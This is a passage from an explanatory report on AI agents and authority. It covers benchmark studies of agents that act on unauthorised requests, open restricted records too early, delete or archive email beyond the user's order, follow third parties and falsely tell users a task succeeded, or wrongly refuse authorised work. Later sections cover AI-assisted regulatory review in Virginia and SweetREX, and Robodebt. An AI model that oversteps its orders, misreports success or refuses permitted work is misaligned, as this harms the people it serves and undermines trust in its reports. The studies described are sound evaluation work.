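| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.0% | 78.5% |

Without the check, Grok did worst of the ten models because it declined only 32% of unauthorised requests. With the check, it did best because it had completed the most authorised work. GPT-5.4 did not improve with the check, since almost all of its errors were failures to act. An office with a complete outside check should therefore choose a model mainly for how much authorised work it finishes. If the check misses some unauthorised requests, though, a model like Grok will often act on them.

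These results date from April and May 2026 and cover models available then. The test also assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent tasks. In an office where only the user may do so, some of the "authorised" requests would be unauthorised. The pattern seen in consulting firms also appeared in a smaller set of 45 pairs in an invented hospital, where the models acted in neither half of 35–42% of the pairs.

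### Reading a record before checking the right to read it

In SudoBench, the software gives the model the facts about authority. In a real office, an agent often has to look for these facts, and some of the records it might open are restricted. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents can check that a request is authorised without breaking a rule in the process.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy allows the payment, and access to the recipient's confidential bank record, only if someone has verified the recipient, and in this case the verification has failed. A careful agent reads the policy, checks the verification and refuses. A hasty agent opens the policy and the bank record together, then sees that the verification failed and also refuses. Both give the right final answer, but the hasty agent has already read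 a record it had no right to open, which can't be undone.

The main test has 100 pairs. The request is authorised in one version of the company's records and unauthorised in the other, and the agent has to query those records to tell which. To pass, it must complete the work in the authorised version and make no unauthorised read or action in either. These are the results for five of the 11 model configurations, most of them much newer than those in SudoBench:

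| Model | Pairs passed | Unauthorised version: only read a protected record | Unauthorised version: took a prohibited action | Authorised version: completed the work | Authorised version: explicitly refused or deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 91.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 45.1% | 9.3% | 1.2% | 54.3% | 45.2% |
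| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 26.0% | 35.9% | 63.1% | 32.2% |

The two leading models score almost the same but have opposite faults. Gemini 4 Neon never took a prohibited action, but it often opened a protected record before refusing. If those reads didn't count against it, it would pass 92.7% of the pairs. GPT 6.2 Astra usually looked up the policy first and seldom opened a record too early, but it refused or put off almost a third of the authorised work.

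Across all 11 configurations, 78.3% of the violations were premature reads, and four in five of those happened at the agent's first step. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already seen enough evidence. These shares depend on the choice of tasks, 42 of which restrict what the agent may read. Zhao and Lin also used models' results when selecting tasks, so the scores are better for comparing kinds of failure than for predicting how often they will occur in an office.

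Wrongful refusals had a different cause here than in SudoBench. In two thirds of the failures on authorised requests, the agent never opened the record that would have shown that the request was authorised.

A short checklist helped with premature reads. Zhao and Lin added about sixty words to a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, naming the policy and the conditions to confirm but not revealing whether the conditions held. Four models' pass rates rose from 31–86% to 97–100%. The set is small, however, and only one model's gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, in tests that covered these tasks and 12 easier ones. A permit office could write something similar: "Before opening an organiser's security plan, confirm that the person asking is assigned to that event." But whoever writes the checklist has to know which rule applies, and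 working that out was the step the agents had missed.

### Staying within the order

An agent can also recognise the right person and then do more than that person ordered. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and an agent that archives and deletes some without asking. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this kind. Four models exceeded their orders in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The overall rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

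Agents exceeded their orders in 14.0% of runs when they asked the user something before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% when they did not ask. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model and the type of task. However, they did not assign agents to ask or not, so agents may have asked more often in runs where they were already being careful.

Agents also sometimes follow requests from people who have no authority over a task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in simulated everyday apps. When such a person asked for a change to the task, the models failed an average of 42% of the tasks they otherwise passed. They seldom treated the message as conflicting with the user's order. In about half of the runs where an agent read the message,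 it made the change and told the user the task had succeeded.

### Carrying out what somebody has approved

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent avoids carrying out actions a person has rejected and finishes those a person has approved. It tests for completion as well because an approval also fails if nothing happens.

Deng and colleagues gave three models 100 online-shopping cases each and ran every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, but left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished. In one case, the user approved changes to two orders, and the agent made one change and then asked again about the other. Leaving the action unfinished was arguably correct in one of the seven cases, because the agent had found a price difference that the user might not have known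 about. Deng and colleagues chose cases that seemed likely to cause trouble, so their figures don't measure how often agents leave approved actions unfinished in ordinary use.

The software around the models lost far more approvals:

- **CrewAI**, a toolkit for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It recorded each approval, but when certain kinds of paused task resumed, it didn't put the approved step back in the queue. After the researchers repaired the software, all 672 went through.
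- **Google's Agent Development Kit** carried out only one of two approved actions when both approvals arrived in a single reply. This happened in all three tasks tested, with each of the three models. When the approvals arrived separately, both actions went through.
- **n8n**, a tool for linking online services into automatic workflows, showed the opposite fault. Of 59 public workflows with an approval step, four carried out the action after the person had chosen "Reject". Three of them never tested the answer, and the fourth wrote "Approved" in its rejection branch.

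A better model would not have prevented any of these faults. If the Director approved two fairs in one message and the software dropped one, the record would show both approvals, but the organiser of the dropped fair would have no permit. All four faulty n8n workflows contained an approval step, so checking for one isn't enough. Someone has to run the workflow, choose "Reject" and check what it does.

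### Which part belongs in the model?

Siu and colleagues conclude that authorisation checks belong in the software around the model. That seems right for any question a program can answer by looking something up, such as who is logged in, what that person may do and how large the event is. A policy decision point can make these checks the same way every time, and the model's interpretation of a request can't override them.

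Hardy's incident suggests that an agent acting on a clerk's request should use the clerk's permissions instead of its own. If the clerk isn't allowed to issue permits, an attempt to issue one will fail, however the model has judged the request. Reading can be restricted in the same way. If the agent can't open a security plan until the records service has checked the person's assignment, the office no longer depends on the agent to look things up in the right order.

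Permissions alone don't cover every case. An agent working through a folder of letters for the Director has the Director's permissions while it reads text that organisers wrote. To block an action that only a letter has asked for, the software would have to trace which text led to which call. Siu and colleagues found no such check in the four programs they examined, and they regard author labels in the prompt as the available substitute until programs can do this tracing. For the few actions that matter most, an office can avoid the problem by requiring live approval of the exact action at the moment it takes effect, as Santos-Grueiro proposes. The agent could then issue only the permits that the Director had approved one by one, whatever the letters said.

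For the street fair, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Who or what should answer it |
|---|---|
| Who sent this request? | Software, from the login |
| Has the Director or the Deputy approved this exact permit? | Software, from the register of approvals |
| May this person see the security plan? | Software, at the records service |
| Does the organiser's letter ask for a new permit or a change to an old one? | The model, with a person confirming if it is unclear |
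| Which records are needed to prepare the file? | The model, with a checklist |
| Should the fair go ahead? | The Director or the Deputy |

The model still needs some judgement about authority, because no office will encode every rule. Zhao and Lin describe that judgement as one layer of defence alongside enforcement by the business systems, and would have a person decide cases that the evidence doesn't resolve. But where the software does cover an action, a model that refuses on a guess only adds delay. It would do better to submit the request to the policy decision point and report the answer. If the request is unauthorised, the call is simply denied, whereas a wrong refusal can leave an organiser without a permit that the Director has already approved.

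The permit office can catch both kinds of error by comparing its approvals with its permits every day. If a permit has no matching approval, the agent or the software acted for someone who wasn't entitled to order it. If the Director approved a permit that was never issued, one of them failed to carry out the order, and a clerk can correct this before the street is due to close.

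## Can AI tell whether a regulation has a basis in statute?

The Director needs power to grant a permit, and the department needs power to make a rule like R2. Government agencies likewise may make regulations, which are binding rules, only within the powers that a legislature has given them by statute. Comparing a regulation with its statute therefore means checking whether an official can follow both texts and whether the agency had the authority to make the regulation.

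### A $200 fee under a $100 statute

Reeve Bull directed Virginia's Office of Regulatory Management (ORM) under Governor Glenn Youngkin. His *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform* gives the example of an agency that charges a $200 fee when the statute authorises only $100. The agency has no power to demand the extra $100. If the statute orders a $100 fee, the two rules also conflict, because nobody can charge an applicant exactly $100 and exactly $200 for the same thing.

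The two defects don't always occur together:

| Statute | Regulation | Conflict? | Authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Charge a $100 fee" | $100 fee | No | Yes |
| "Charge a fee" | $200 fee | No | Yes |
| "Charge a $100 fee" | $200 fee | Yes | No |
| Repealed, with nothing in its place | $200 fee | No | No |

A search for contradictions would miss the case in the last row. Once the legislature has repealed the statute, the fee has no basis in statute, but it doesn't contradict any other rule.

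Bull sorts regulations into mandatory, discretionary and unauthorised. Let $P$ be the set of options that the statute leaves open to the agency, counting "no rule" as an option, and let $r$ be the regulation it adopted. Then $r$ is

- mandatory if $P = \{r\}$
- discretionary if $r \in P$ and $P$ has other members
- unauthorised if $r \notin P$.

An agency has to correct an unauthorised regulation and may change a discretionary one, but only the legislature can change what a mandatory one requires. However, an agency can't always repeal a discretionary regulation. If a statute says "charge a fee", $P$ contains many amounts but not "no rule", so the agency can lower the fee but can't abolish it.

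Proving that a regulation has no authority requires establishing that no statute supports it, whereas two passages are enough to prove a contradiction. Virginia's tool compared each regulation with the statute it cites, so a lawful rule with an incomplete citation could look unauthorised. Such a rule needs a better citation rather than repeal.

### Virginia's pilot

Youngkin launched the pilot in July 2025 with Executive Order 51. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025) describes an AI tool that would scan all the state's regulations and guidance documents. It would flag regulations that contradict a statute, along with redundant rules and wording that agencies could shorten. Reason reported that ORM had already hired Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded in December 2024, to do the work. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025) describes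 a three-month contract worth $150,000.

The accounts of Bull, VPM News and others suggest this sequence:

1. The software collects Virginia's regulations and the relevant state and federal law, and divides them into separate provisions.
2. It compares each regulation with the statute cited and labels each requirement mandatory or discretionary.
3. It flags requirements that may lack authority, for instance because they cite a repealed statute, and those that may contradict the statute.
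4. It drafts possible changes, and the agency receives a report.
5. Agency staff decide what to change. The order gave them four weeks to report their plans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Virginia expands use of AI to cut red tape under Youngkin order*.

The tool also made comparisons unrelated to legal authority. Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* reports Bull's example of barbers, who need 1,000 hours of training in Virginia but might need only 800 in another state. The shorter course may be better policy, but that doesn't make Virginia's requirement any less lawful. The tool could also produce a rough analysis of a rule's costs and benefits in about 20 seconds, or a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes. When it found no source for a figure, it supplied a guess and labeled it as one.

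### How much of Virginia's reduction came from AI?

Youngkin's administration often presented the pilot alongside a much larger deregulation drive that began in 2022. When Youngkin announced the pilot, agencies had "streamlined" 26.8% of their regulatory requirements. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) gives a final figure of 35.70%, or 119,784 of 335,511 requirements. About three quarters of the reduction therefore came before the pilot.

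AI can have contributed at most roughly the remaining 8.9 percentage points, about 30,000 requirements, unless agencies had acted on its findings before the launch. Its contribution may be much smaller, since agencies were still cutting rules in the ordinary way. Bull writes that the pilot identified "a wide variety" of further opportunities but doesn't say how many, or how many of them agencies adopted.

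The totals also don't measure how many unlawful rules Virginia removed. In ORM's table, the housing and transport agencies account for 77% of the reduction. One change to the rules on access to state highways made up 21,684 of the first 89,000 cuts, according to VPM News. ORM also gave partial credit for rules that agencies relaxed without repealing. When a licensing board cut the training required of cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it received credit for a third of the associated requirements, although nobody had suggested that requiring 1,500 hours exceeded the board's powers. Agencies also removed long technical documents they had stopped enforcing. Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, told VPM News that removing text nobody reads may bring little economic benefit.

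### After the change of governor

The pilot ended soon after Abigail Spanberger succeeded Youngkin. In January 2026, the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) reported that ORM "will not be continued under Governor Spanberger". The department was assessing a bill that would write ORM into law and require it to use AI. The department put ORM's past spending on AI software and consultants at $250,000, which is $100,000 more than the reported value of the Vulcan contract.

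Virginia Governor Spanberger then ended the pilot's legal basis with *Executive Order 17 (2026)*, in force since 1 July. It rescinds Executive Order 51 and all guidance on the "AI Regulatory Reduction Pilot", and refers to the "former" ORM. Executive Order 51 had also required agencies to use AI in their regulatory reviews, which state law mandates every four years. Government Technology reported that this requirement covered reviews after 31 December 2025, so it applied for only six months.

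Both checks continue without the pilot. Every four years, an agency must consider how much each regulation conflicts with federal or state law, and the Attorney General's office must confirm that a statute authorizes it. Before most new regulations go to the budget department, that office also writes a memorandum on the agency's legal power. The order doesn't prohibit AI, so staff could still use it to prepare these reviews.

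Michael Webert, a Republican state legislator, objected in Cardinal News (2026) that the new order removes central review, advance notice of planned regulations and some economic analysis. The article doesn't mention the AI tool.

### How SweetREX sorts regulations

Federal officials have tried the same kind of comparison. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind. More detail is public about SweetREX, which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting group, pitched to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in the summer of 2025.

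The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the SweetREX slides and reviewer guide through freedom of information requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. In the released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the tool's findings appear in a spreadsheet with one row for each section of a regulation. The "Statutorily Required" column contains YES or NO, with an explanation. The reviewer chooses one of three responses:

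- **AGREE** accepts the finding.
- **DISAGREE** reverses it, so a section marked NO stays and a section marked YES goes.
- **EXCLUDE** takes the section out of the exercise, for instance because another proceeding already covers it.

If a section stays, the reviewer considers whether to delete parts of it. The software turns the completed spreadsheet into a marked-up regulation and draft legal notices, using the reviewer's explanations. Lawyers edit the drafts, which then go to the White House office that reviews regulations.

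Whether a statute requires a rule is the wrong test for authority. Read literally, that test gives a NO for an unauthorised $200 fee, but also for a lawful $200 fee under a statute that leaves the amount to the agency. Both rules would be candidates for deletion, although the agency must correct only the unauthorised one. The tool may have been less strict in practice, since one sample YES in the guide appears to rely on a provision that merely authorises something. Reviewers can keep a section that is necessary "for another reason", but they have to argue for it.

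The tool receives only the statutes that the official online code of regulations cites for each section and for the part that contains it. The software fetches their text from the House of Representatives' website. If the citations omit a relevant statute, a reviewer who reads only the tool's explanation may not notice that it is missing.

### Nine criteria, only some of them about authority

The guide lists nine grounds for eliminating a regulation, which DOGE derived from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, and from Executive Order 14219. *Loper Bright* requires courts to judge for themselves whether an agency has acted within its statutory authority, without deferring to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

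| | Ground for elimination | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clear basis in the best reading of the statute | Authority |
| 2 | Serious constitutional concerns, or beyond federal power | Authority and constitutional limits |
| 3 | An unlawful delegation of legislative power | Authority |
| 4 | A major issue without clear authorisation from Congress | Authority |
| 5 | Private costs appear to outweigh public benefits | Policy merit |
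| 6 | Unjustified harm to innovation or economic development | Policy merit |
| 7 | Undue burden on small or private businesses | Policy merit |
| 8 | Only repeats the statute | Drafting |
| 9 | Treats people differently by race | Lawfulness of the content |

Criteria 5 to 7 don't test legal authority. A regulation can be expensive, slow down an industry and burden small shops and still be within the agency's powers. The guide describes these criteria as matters of high-level policy.

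Applying a policy criterion can even lead to a recommendation to delete a rule that a statute requires. Suppose Congress orders an agency to charge every shop a $100 fee. An analyst may reasonably think this burdens small shops too much, but the agency can't abolish the fee on that ground. The YES in the "Statutorily Required" column should protect such a rule, as long as the tool has interpreted the statute correctly and no reviewer overrides the YES.

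An agency must give reasons when it repeals a rule, so it also has to know which ground it is relying on. If it lacks the power to keep the rule, it has no policy choice to justify. If it thinks the rule costs too much, it needs evidence about costs and benefits. If an agency repeals a lawful rule because it wrongly believes the statute forbids the rule, a court can send the decision back because the agency never considered whether the rule was worth keeping.

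### Deletion as the default

The guide tells reviewers that the proposed eliminations are "the default case". It also asks for longer explanations from reviewers who want to keep something:

| Tool's finding | Reviewer's response | Result | Reasons requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Agree | Section deleted | None |
| Not required | Disagree | Section kept | About 3–4 sentences |
| Required | Agree | Section kept, parts may go | None |
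| Required | Disagree | Section deleted | About 1 sentence |

The same difference applies to individual clauses within a section. Keeping a section also creates more work, because the reviewer then has to go through its clauses, while a deleted section needs almost no further review.

This could tilt the outcome even if the tool were unbiased. Suppose it makes 80 mistakes, 40 that would delete a needed section and 40 that would keep an unneeded one. If reviewers correct half of the wrong deletions, which take four sentences to reverse, and three quarters of the wrong retentions, which take one, the department loses 20 needed sections and keeps 10 unneeded ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect at HUD. The department could measure it by giving a random half of its reviewers a version in which keeping the section is the default, then comparing the two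 groups' decisions on the same sections.

Deleting a rule by default makes some sense when the agency may have exceeded its powers. The agency should be able to point to the statute that supports the rule, and it is reasonable to ask for a few sentences of explanation. But this argument doesn't apply to rules that the tool flags because of their cost, since Congress may have left the judgement about cost to the agency. It also doesn't explain why a reviewer needs to write only one sentence to delete a section that the tool classifies as legally required. If that classification is correct, the deletion violates the statute.

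The prompt itself may bias the results. A person familiar with the released records told FedScoop that language models tend to adopt the outcome their users prefer, so a prompt written to find deletions will produce many. Bull acknowledges that public models are "eager to please" but found this fairly simple to override in Virginia by instructing the tool to indicate when it had no source. That instruction may reduce invented evidence, but it wouldn't correct the bias in a prompt written to find rules to cut.

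Reviewers at HUD would also have had targets to meet. DOGE promised in its slides to help agencies cut ten rules for each new one and finish their deletion plans within weeks. Newhouse (2025) reported in Government Executive that an expert at a panel described relying on an AI answer because it seems confident as "deeply problematic".

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers can mark a section "CONFLICT TO BE RESOLVED" to show that they disagree with an earlier reviewer's recommendation, not that two rules conflict. They must contact the person listed for that section to settle the disagreement. The guide doesn't state who prevails if the programme's policy lead wants to delete a section and its lead lawyer wants to keep it.

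The mark goes in the columns that record whether the policy and legal reviews are complete. According to the guide, these columns are for the department's own tracking and "the AI app does not refer to these". So the software could draft a notice repealing a section that a lawyer had marked as disputed, or that no lawyer had approved. People would still edit the draft, but they would discover the dispute only if one of them checked the spreadsheet. A safer design would not produce the notice until both reviews were complete and no conflict remained.

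### Speed and human review

Supporters value these tools mainly for their coverage. Bull argues that AI can do in hours what might take a person months or years, which makes it possible to check the entire federal code of regulations. Without AI, reviews may not happen at all. ORM reports that Virginia's agencies had largely ignored the reviews due every four years or approved their old rules without real analysis. Even a tool that makes many mistakes could be useful if it found a fee based on a repealed statute that nobody had looked at for 20 years.

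They also stress that staff make the final decision. Bull told Route Fifty that there would "absolutely still be a human in the loop", and in DOGE's slides, the agency's policy and legal teams make all decisions. In Bull's experience, reviewing the AI's output is far faster than producing the same analysis from scratch.

How much protection this gives depends on what the review involves. A lawyer can catch a misreading by looking up the statute, but this uses up some of the time the tool saves. Reading only the tool's summary is faster but catches less. Bull also told VPM News that teams using AI could be much smaller, which would leave fewer people to check more findings.

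Critics doubt that a model can make the legal judgement. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that *Loper Bright* describes only vaguely how Congress may delegate authority, and that it is "infeasible" for a language model to reach reasoned judgements on that basis. This seems too sweeping for simple cases, such as a $200 fee when the statute allows only $100. The objection is stronger for criteria 1 and 4, where competent lawyers disagree about the best reading of a statute. Bull suggests telling a model to adopt the perspective of an appeals judge and use the available case law. Virginia did not use AI to apply *Loper Bright*, so the pilot provides no evidence on whether this works.

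### No published error rate

Neither Virginia nor DOGE appears to have published an error rate. Bull's article and the SweetREX guide contain none. Tests of conflict detection on other texts can't substitute for one, since a model that is good at spotting two incompatible fees may still be bad at deciding whether "the public interest" covers a particular emissions rule.

Even a tool with a 1% error rate would mislabel about 3,400 of Virginia's 335,511 requirements. If the tool wrongly labels a rule mandatory, an unnecessary rule may survive, but if it wrongly labels a rule unauthorised, people may lose a protection that the legislature intended.

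An agency could measure the rate without much difficulty. Lawyers would classify a random sample of sections without seeing the tool's answers, then compare the results. If they checked $n$ of the sections that the tool had marked "not required" and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate for such findings was below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 sections, the limit is 1%. The sample should also include sections marked "required", and two lawyers should each classify some of the sections to show how often they disagree. Coglianese called more broadly for testing several models and continuing to check their performance as the stakes rise.

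### Which rules did AI help to write or repeal?

Accounts differ on how widely SweetREX was used. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* states that DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations, and that staff had to justify any disagreement in writing. It also says that DOGE reportedly used the tool to write all the deregulatory rules at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. FedScoop's source could not tell from the records whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses does not list SweetREX, and its press office did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the department had deployed it.

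The released records also have gaps. The public version of one slide shows only its title, "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", and the words "Exemption 5", which refer to the freedom of information law's exception for internal deliberations. Outsiders can read the nine criteria but cannot tell how strictly the tool applied them.

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that anyone who wants to challenge a rule in court because of improper AI use must first know that AI helped write it. Agencies don't disclose this for individual rules, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Under this presumption, courts assume that officials have done their work properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Dooling thinks AI undermines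 the reason for the presumption, because courts can no longer assume that agencies control the writing of their own rules.

Some mistakes can be challenged even if the agency does not disclose its use of AI. If a notice repeals a section because "the statute does not authorise it", opponents can read the statute, and under *Loper Bright* a court will interpret it independently. It makes no difference whether a person or a model misread the statute. Disclosure matters more when an agency gives a policy reason, because a court then asks how the agency reached its decision and whether it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. A model might have given weight to such a factor without anyone at the agency knowing.

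Buying a model from a private company can make it harder for an agency to find out how the model was trained. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini. A commentary in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the government's rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to getting details of a model's training. It concludes that an agency that buys a model under those rules generally can't use it in rulemaking and still comply with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make regulations. The purchasing rules and the Act would conflict in this way only if the Act requires an agency to explain how its software works. If an agency used SweetREX to find regulations to review, and its own lawyers then analysed each statute afresh, it could explain its decision without knowing how Google trained Gemini.

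Courts have yet to settle these questions. Former federal officials warned in 2026 that judges might overturn agency actions taken with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. No court appears to have set aside a regulation or a repeal on that ground. DOGE, by contrast, promised HUD's lawyers in its slides that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court". A flag can do that only if the statute supports it, which the agency would have to show the judge from the text of the law.

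## What happens when software applies a rule that the law does not contain?

A government can impose a rule that appears in no regulation by building it into the software that produces its letters and bills. Australia did this between July 2015 and November 2019 with a debt-collection system known as Robodebt. The government used it to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received social security benefits. It later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for those claims.

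Robodebt used automated data matching, in which a program compares two sets of records, followed by fixed arithmetic. It did not use machine learning, but it matters for AI-assisted decisions because the rule in its software departed from the statute and repeated warnings did not stop it. A language model can also apply a rule that the law does not contain. New York City's chatbot, for example, gave businesses advice that contradicted city law.

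### From tax record to debt notice

From July 2010, Australia's social security statute applied its income test to each fortnight (two weeks) separately, so a person with irregular work could be entitled to a different amount each time. Recipients reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment that approved the first class action settlement, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court describes how the system worked:

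1. The software took a person's employment income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights under review. This is income averaging.
2. It compared the averaged income with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the figures by a set date.
4. If the person sent nothing, or too little, the system treated the average as the true income and the person's own reports as wrong.
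5. It then recalculated the benefit and sent a letter demanding the difference.

Many people had trouble answering the first letter, because it could require payslips and bank statements from several years earlier.

### How averaging creates a debt

Mia is an invented person who earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the next 13. She is registered for a benefit all year and reports her income correctly. The benefit is also invented, and simpler than the real ones. It pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. If $y$ is the income in a fortnight, the benefit is

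$$b(y) = \max\bigl(0,\; 600 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\; y - 200)\bigr).$$

Mia's income for the year is $26,000. Divided by 26, that is $1,000 a fortnight, an amount she never earned in any fortnight.

| Fortnights | Real income | Benefit paid | Averaged income | Benefit on averaged income | Apparent overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | $2,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $200 | –$200 each |
| 14–26 | $0 | $600 | $1,000 | $200 | $400 each |
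| Whole year | $26,000 | $7,800 | $26,000 | $5,200 | $2,600 |

Under the fortnightly test, Mia received what she was entitled to and owes nothing. Under averaging, she owes $2,600. If the software counted only the fortnights in which she seems to have received too much, she would owe $5,200.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, and it can give the right total for someone whose pay varies a little. A person who earns $800 one fortnight and $1,200 the next is entitled to $300 and then $100, the same $400 total as for two fortnights at $1,000. Errors arise when income crosses a point where the formula changes, such as the $1,400 at which this benefit reaches zero. People who move between full-time work and no work cross that point often. As Murphy points out, many recipients have casual or intermittent jobs, so officials should have seen that an average would not match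 their real income.

Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earns nothing in one fortnight and $400 in the next is entitled to $1,100 in total, but averaging their income to $200 a fortnight would give an entitlement of $1,200. So averaging is unreliable even for a government that cares only about recovering money.

### What the courts said about the rule

The test case concerned Deanna Amato, whom Centrelink billed for $2,754. InnovationAus reported that Centrelink had sent its letters to an old address, and that she learned of the debt only when the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, Centrelink had spread her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights and added a 10% penalty.

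According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), its lawyers asked the Federal Court whether the government could lawfully replace their client's reported income with averaged tax data. Centrelink cancelled her debt in September 2019, but the case continued. About a week before the hearing, the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful. On 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders stated that the available material could not support a finding that she owed the amount claimed. She also received $92 in interest, according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* (2019).

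Because the government conceded, nobody defended averaging at a trial. The clearest statement of what was wrong with it is a declaration in the 2021 judgment, which the government also accepted. A decision that a person owed a debt was invalid if all of these were true:

- the benefit depended on the person's income in each fortnight
- the government assumed a higher income than the person had reported for the fortnight in question
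- it relied only on tax office data, with no evidence that the person had earned a constant amount or other support for the assumption
- it had calculated the assumed income by averaging.

The third condition shows that dividing by 26 was only part of the fault. If payslips had shown that someone earned $1,000 every fortnight, the average would have matched the evidence. But the software also applied a second rule that was not in the law, which counted the average as proof if a person failed to disprove it. Amato never received the letters, so she could not have disproved the average, and the system still produced a debt.

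The software's method of determining income conflicted with the statute's. It also lacked legal authority, so a decision based only on the software's figure had no legal effect.

### Who saw the problem, and when?

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, examined the scheme under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* traces it to a proposal by the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink. The Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The warnings began before that, as LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in a lawyers' magazine, recounts from the Commission's report:

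| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | An internal Human Services paper sets out the main features of the scheme and identifies no legal barrier |
| October 2014 | The idea reaches a second department, Social Services, but Human Services is to develop it alone |
| November 2014 | Social Services obtains legal advice that income averaging does not accord with the legislation |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins |
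| By 30 May 2017 | A tribunal that reviews government decisions has rejected averaging in about 29 cases |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaging alone, and a week later consents to the orders in Amato's case |

In 2014, about eight months before the scheme began, lawyers compared the proposed rule with the statute and found the fault. The Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed their advice at the time to Human Services, which was designing the scheme.

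The best place to stop Robodebt was between writing the rules and programming them. For very little money compared with the cost of what followed, the department could have required a written legal opinion on every formula before anyone programmed it, and sent that opinion to everyone who had to approve the project.

A person at the approval step might also have stopped individual debts. An official who opened Amato's file would have found an annual income total but no evidence of what she earned in any particular fortnight. But this would have worked only if the official was free to reject the average, rather than instructed to accept it.

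The tribunal's decisions gave the government a third chance. Each decision settled only one person's case, and the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else. Murphy writes that the government should have followed the decisions or, if it disagreed, appealed so that a court could decide the question for good. It did neither, and the scheme ran for another two and a half years after the last of the 29 decisions. Several inquiries by oversight agencies also failed to end it, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

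Views on whether officials knew that the scheme was unlawful changed as more evidence came out. In 2021 Murphy found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, with far more documents and testimony, Holmes reached a harsher view. Her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes "dishonesty and collusion to prevent the Scheme's lack of legal foundation coming to light". If people are hiding a legal problem, a better checking tool will not help unless somebody outside the project sees its results.

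### What the scheme cost

The government collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each. In 2020 it cancelled all debts based on averaging and promised to return the money. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that year. By the time of the first settlement, the government had refunded $707.9 million.

That settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added $112 million, including legal costs. Murphy expected about 394,000 people to benefit, which is less than $300 each on average. The sum was small because it was mainly interest on money the government had already returned or promised to return. About 202,000 other members of the class action received nothing because Centrelink had calculated their debts largely from payslips and bank statements. Murphy doubted that a debt based on accurate records became unlawful just because a Robodebt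 letter had prompted the person to send them.

The evidence that the Royal Commission uncovered led to a second class action settlement, the largest in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of the $548.5 million package, an average of $3,800 each.

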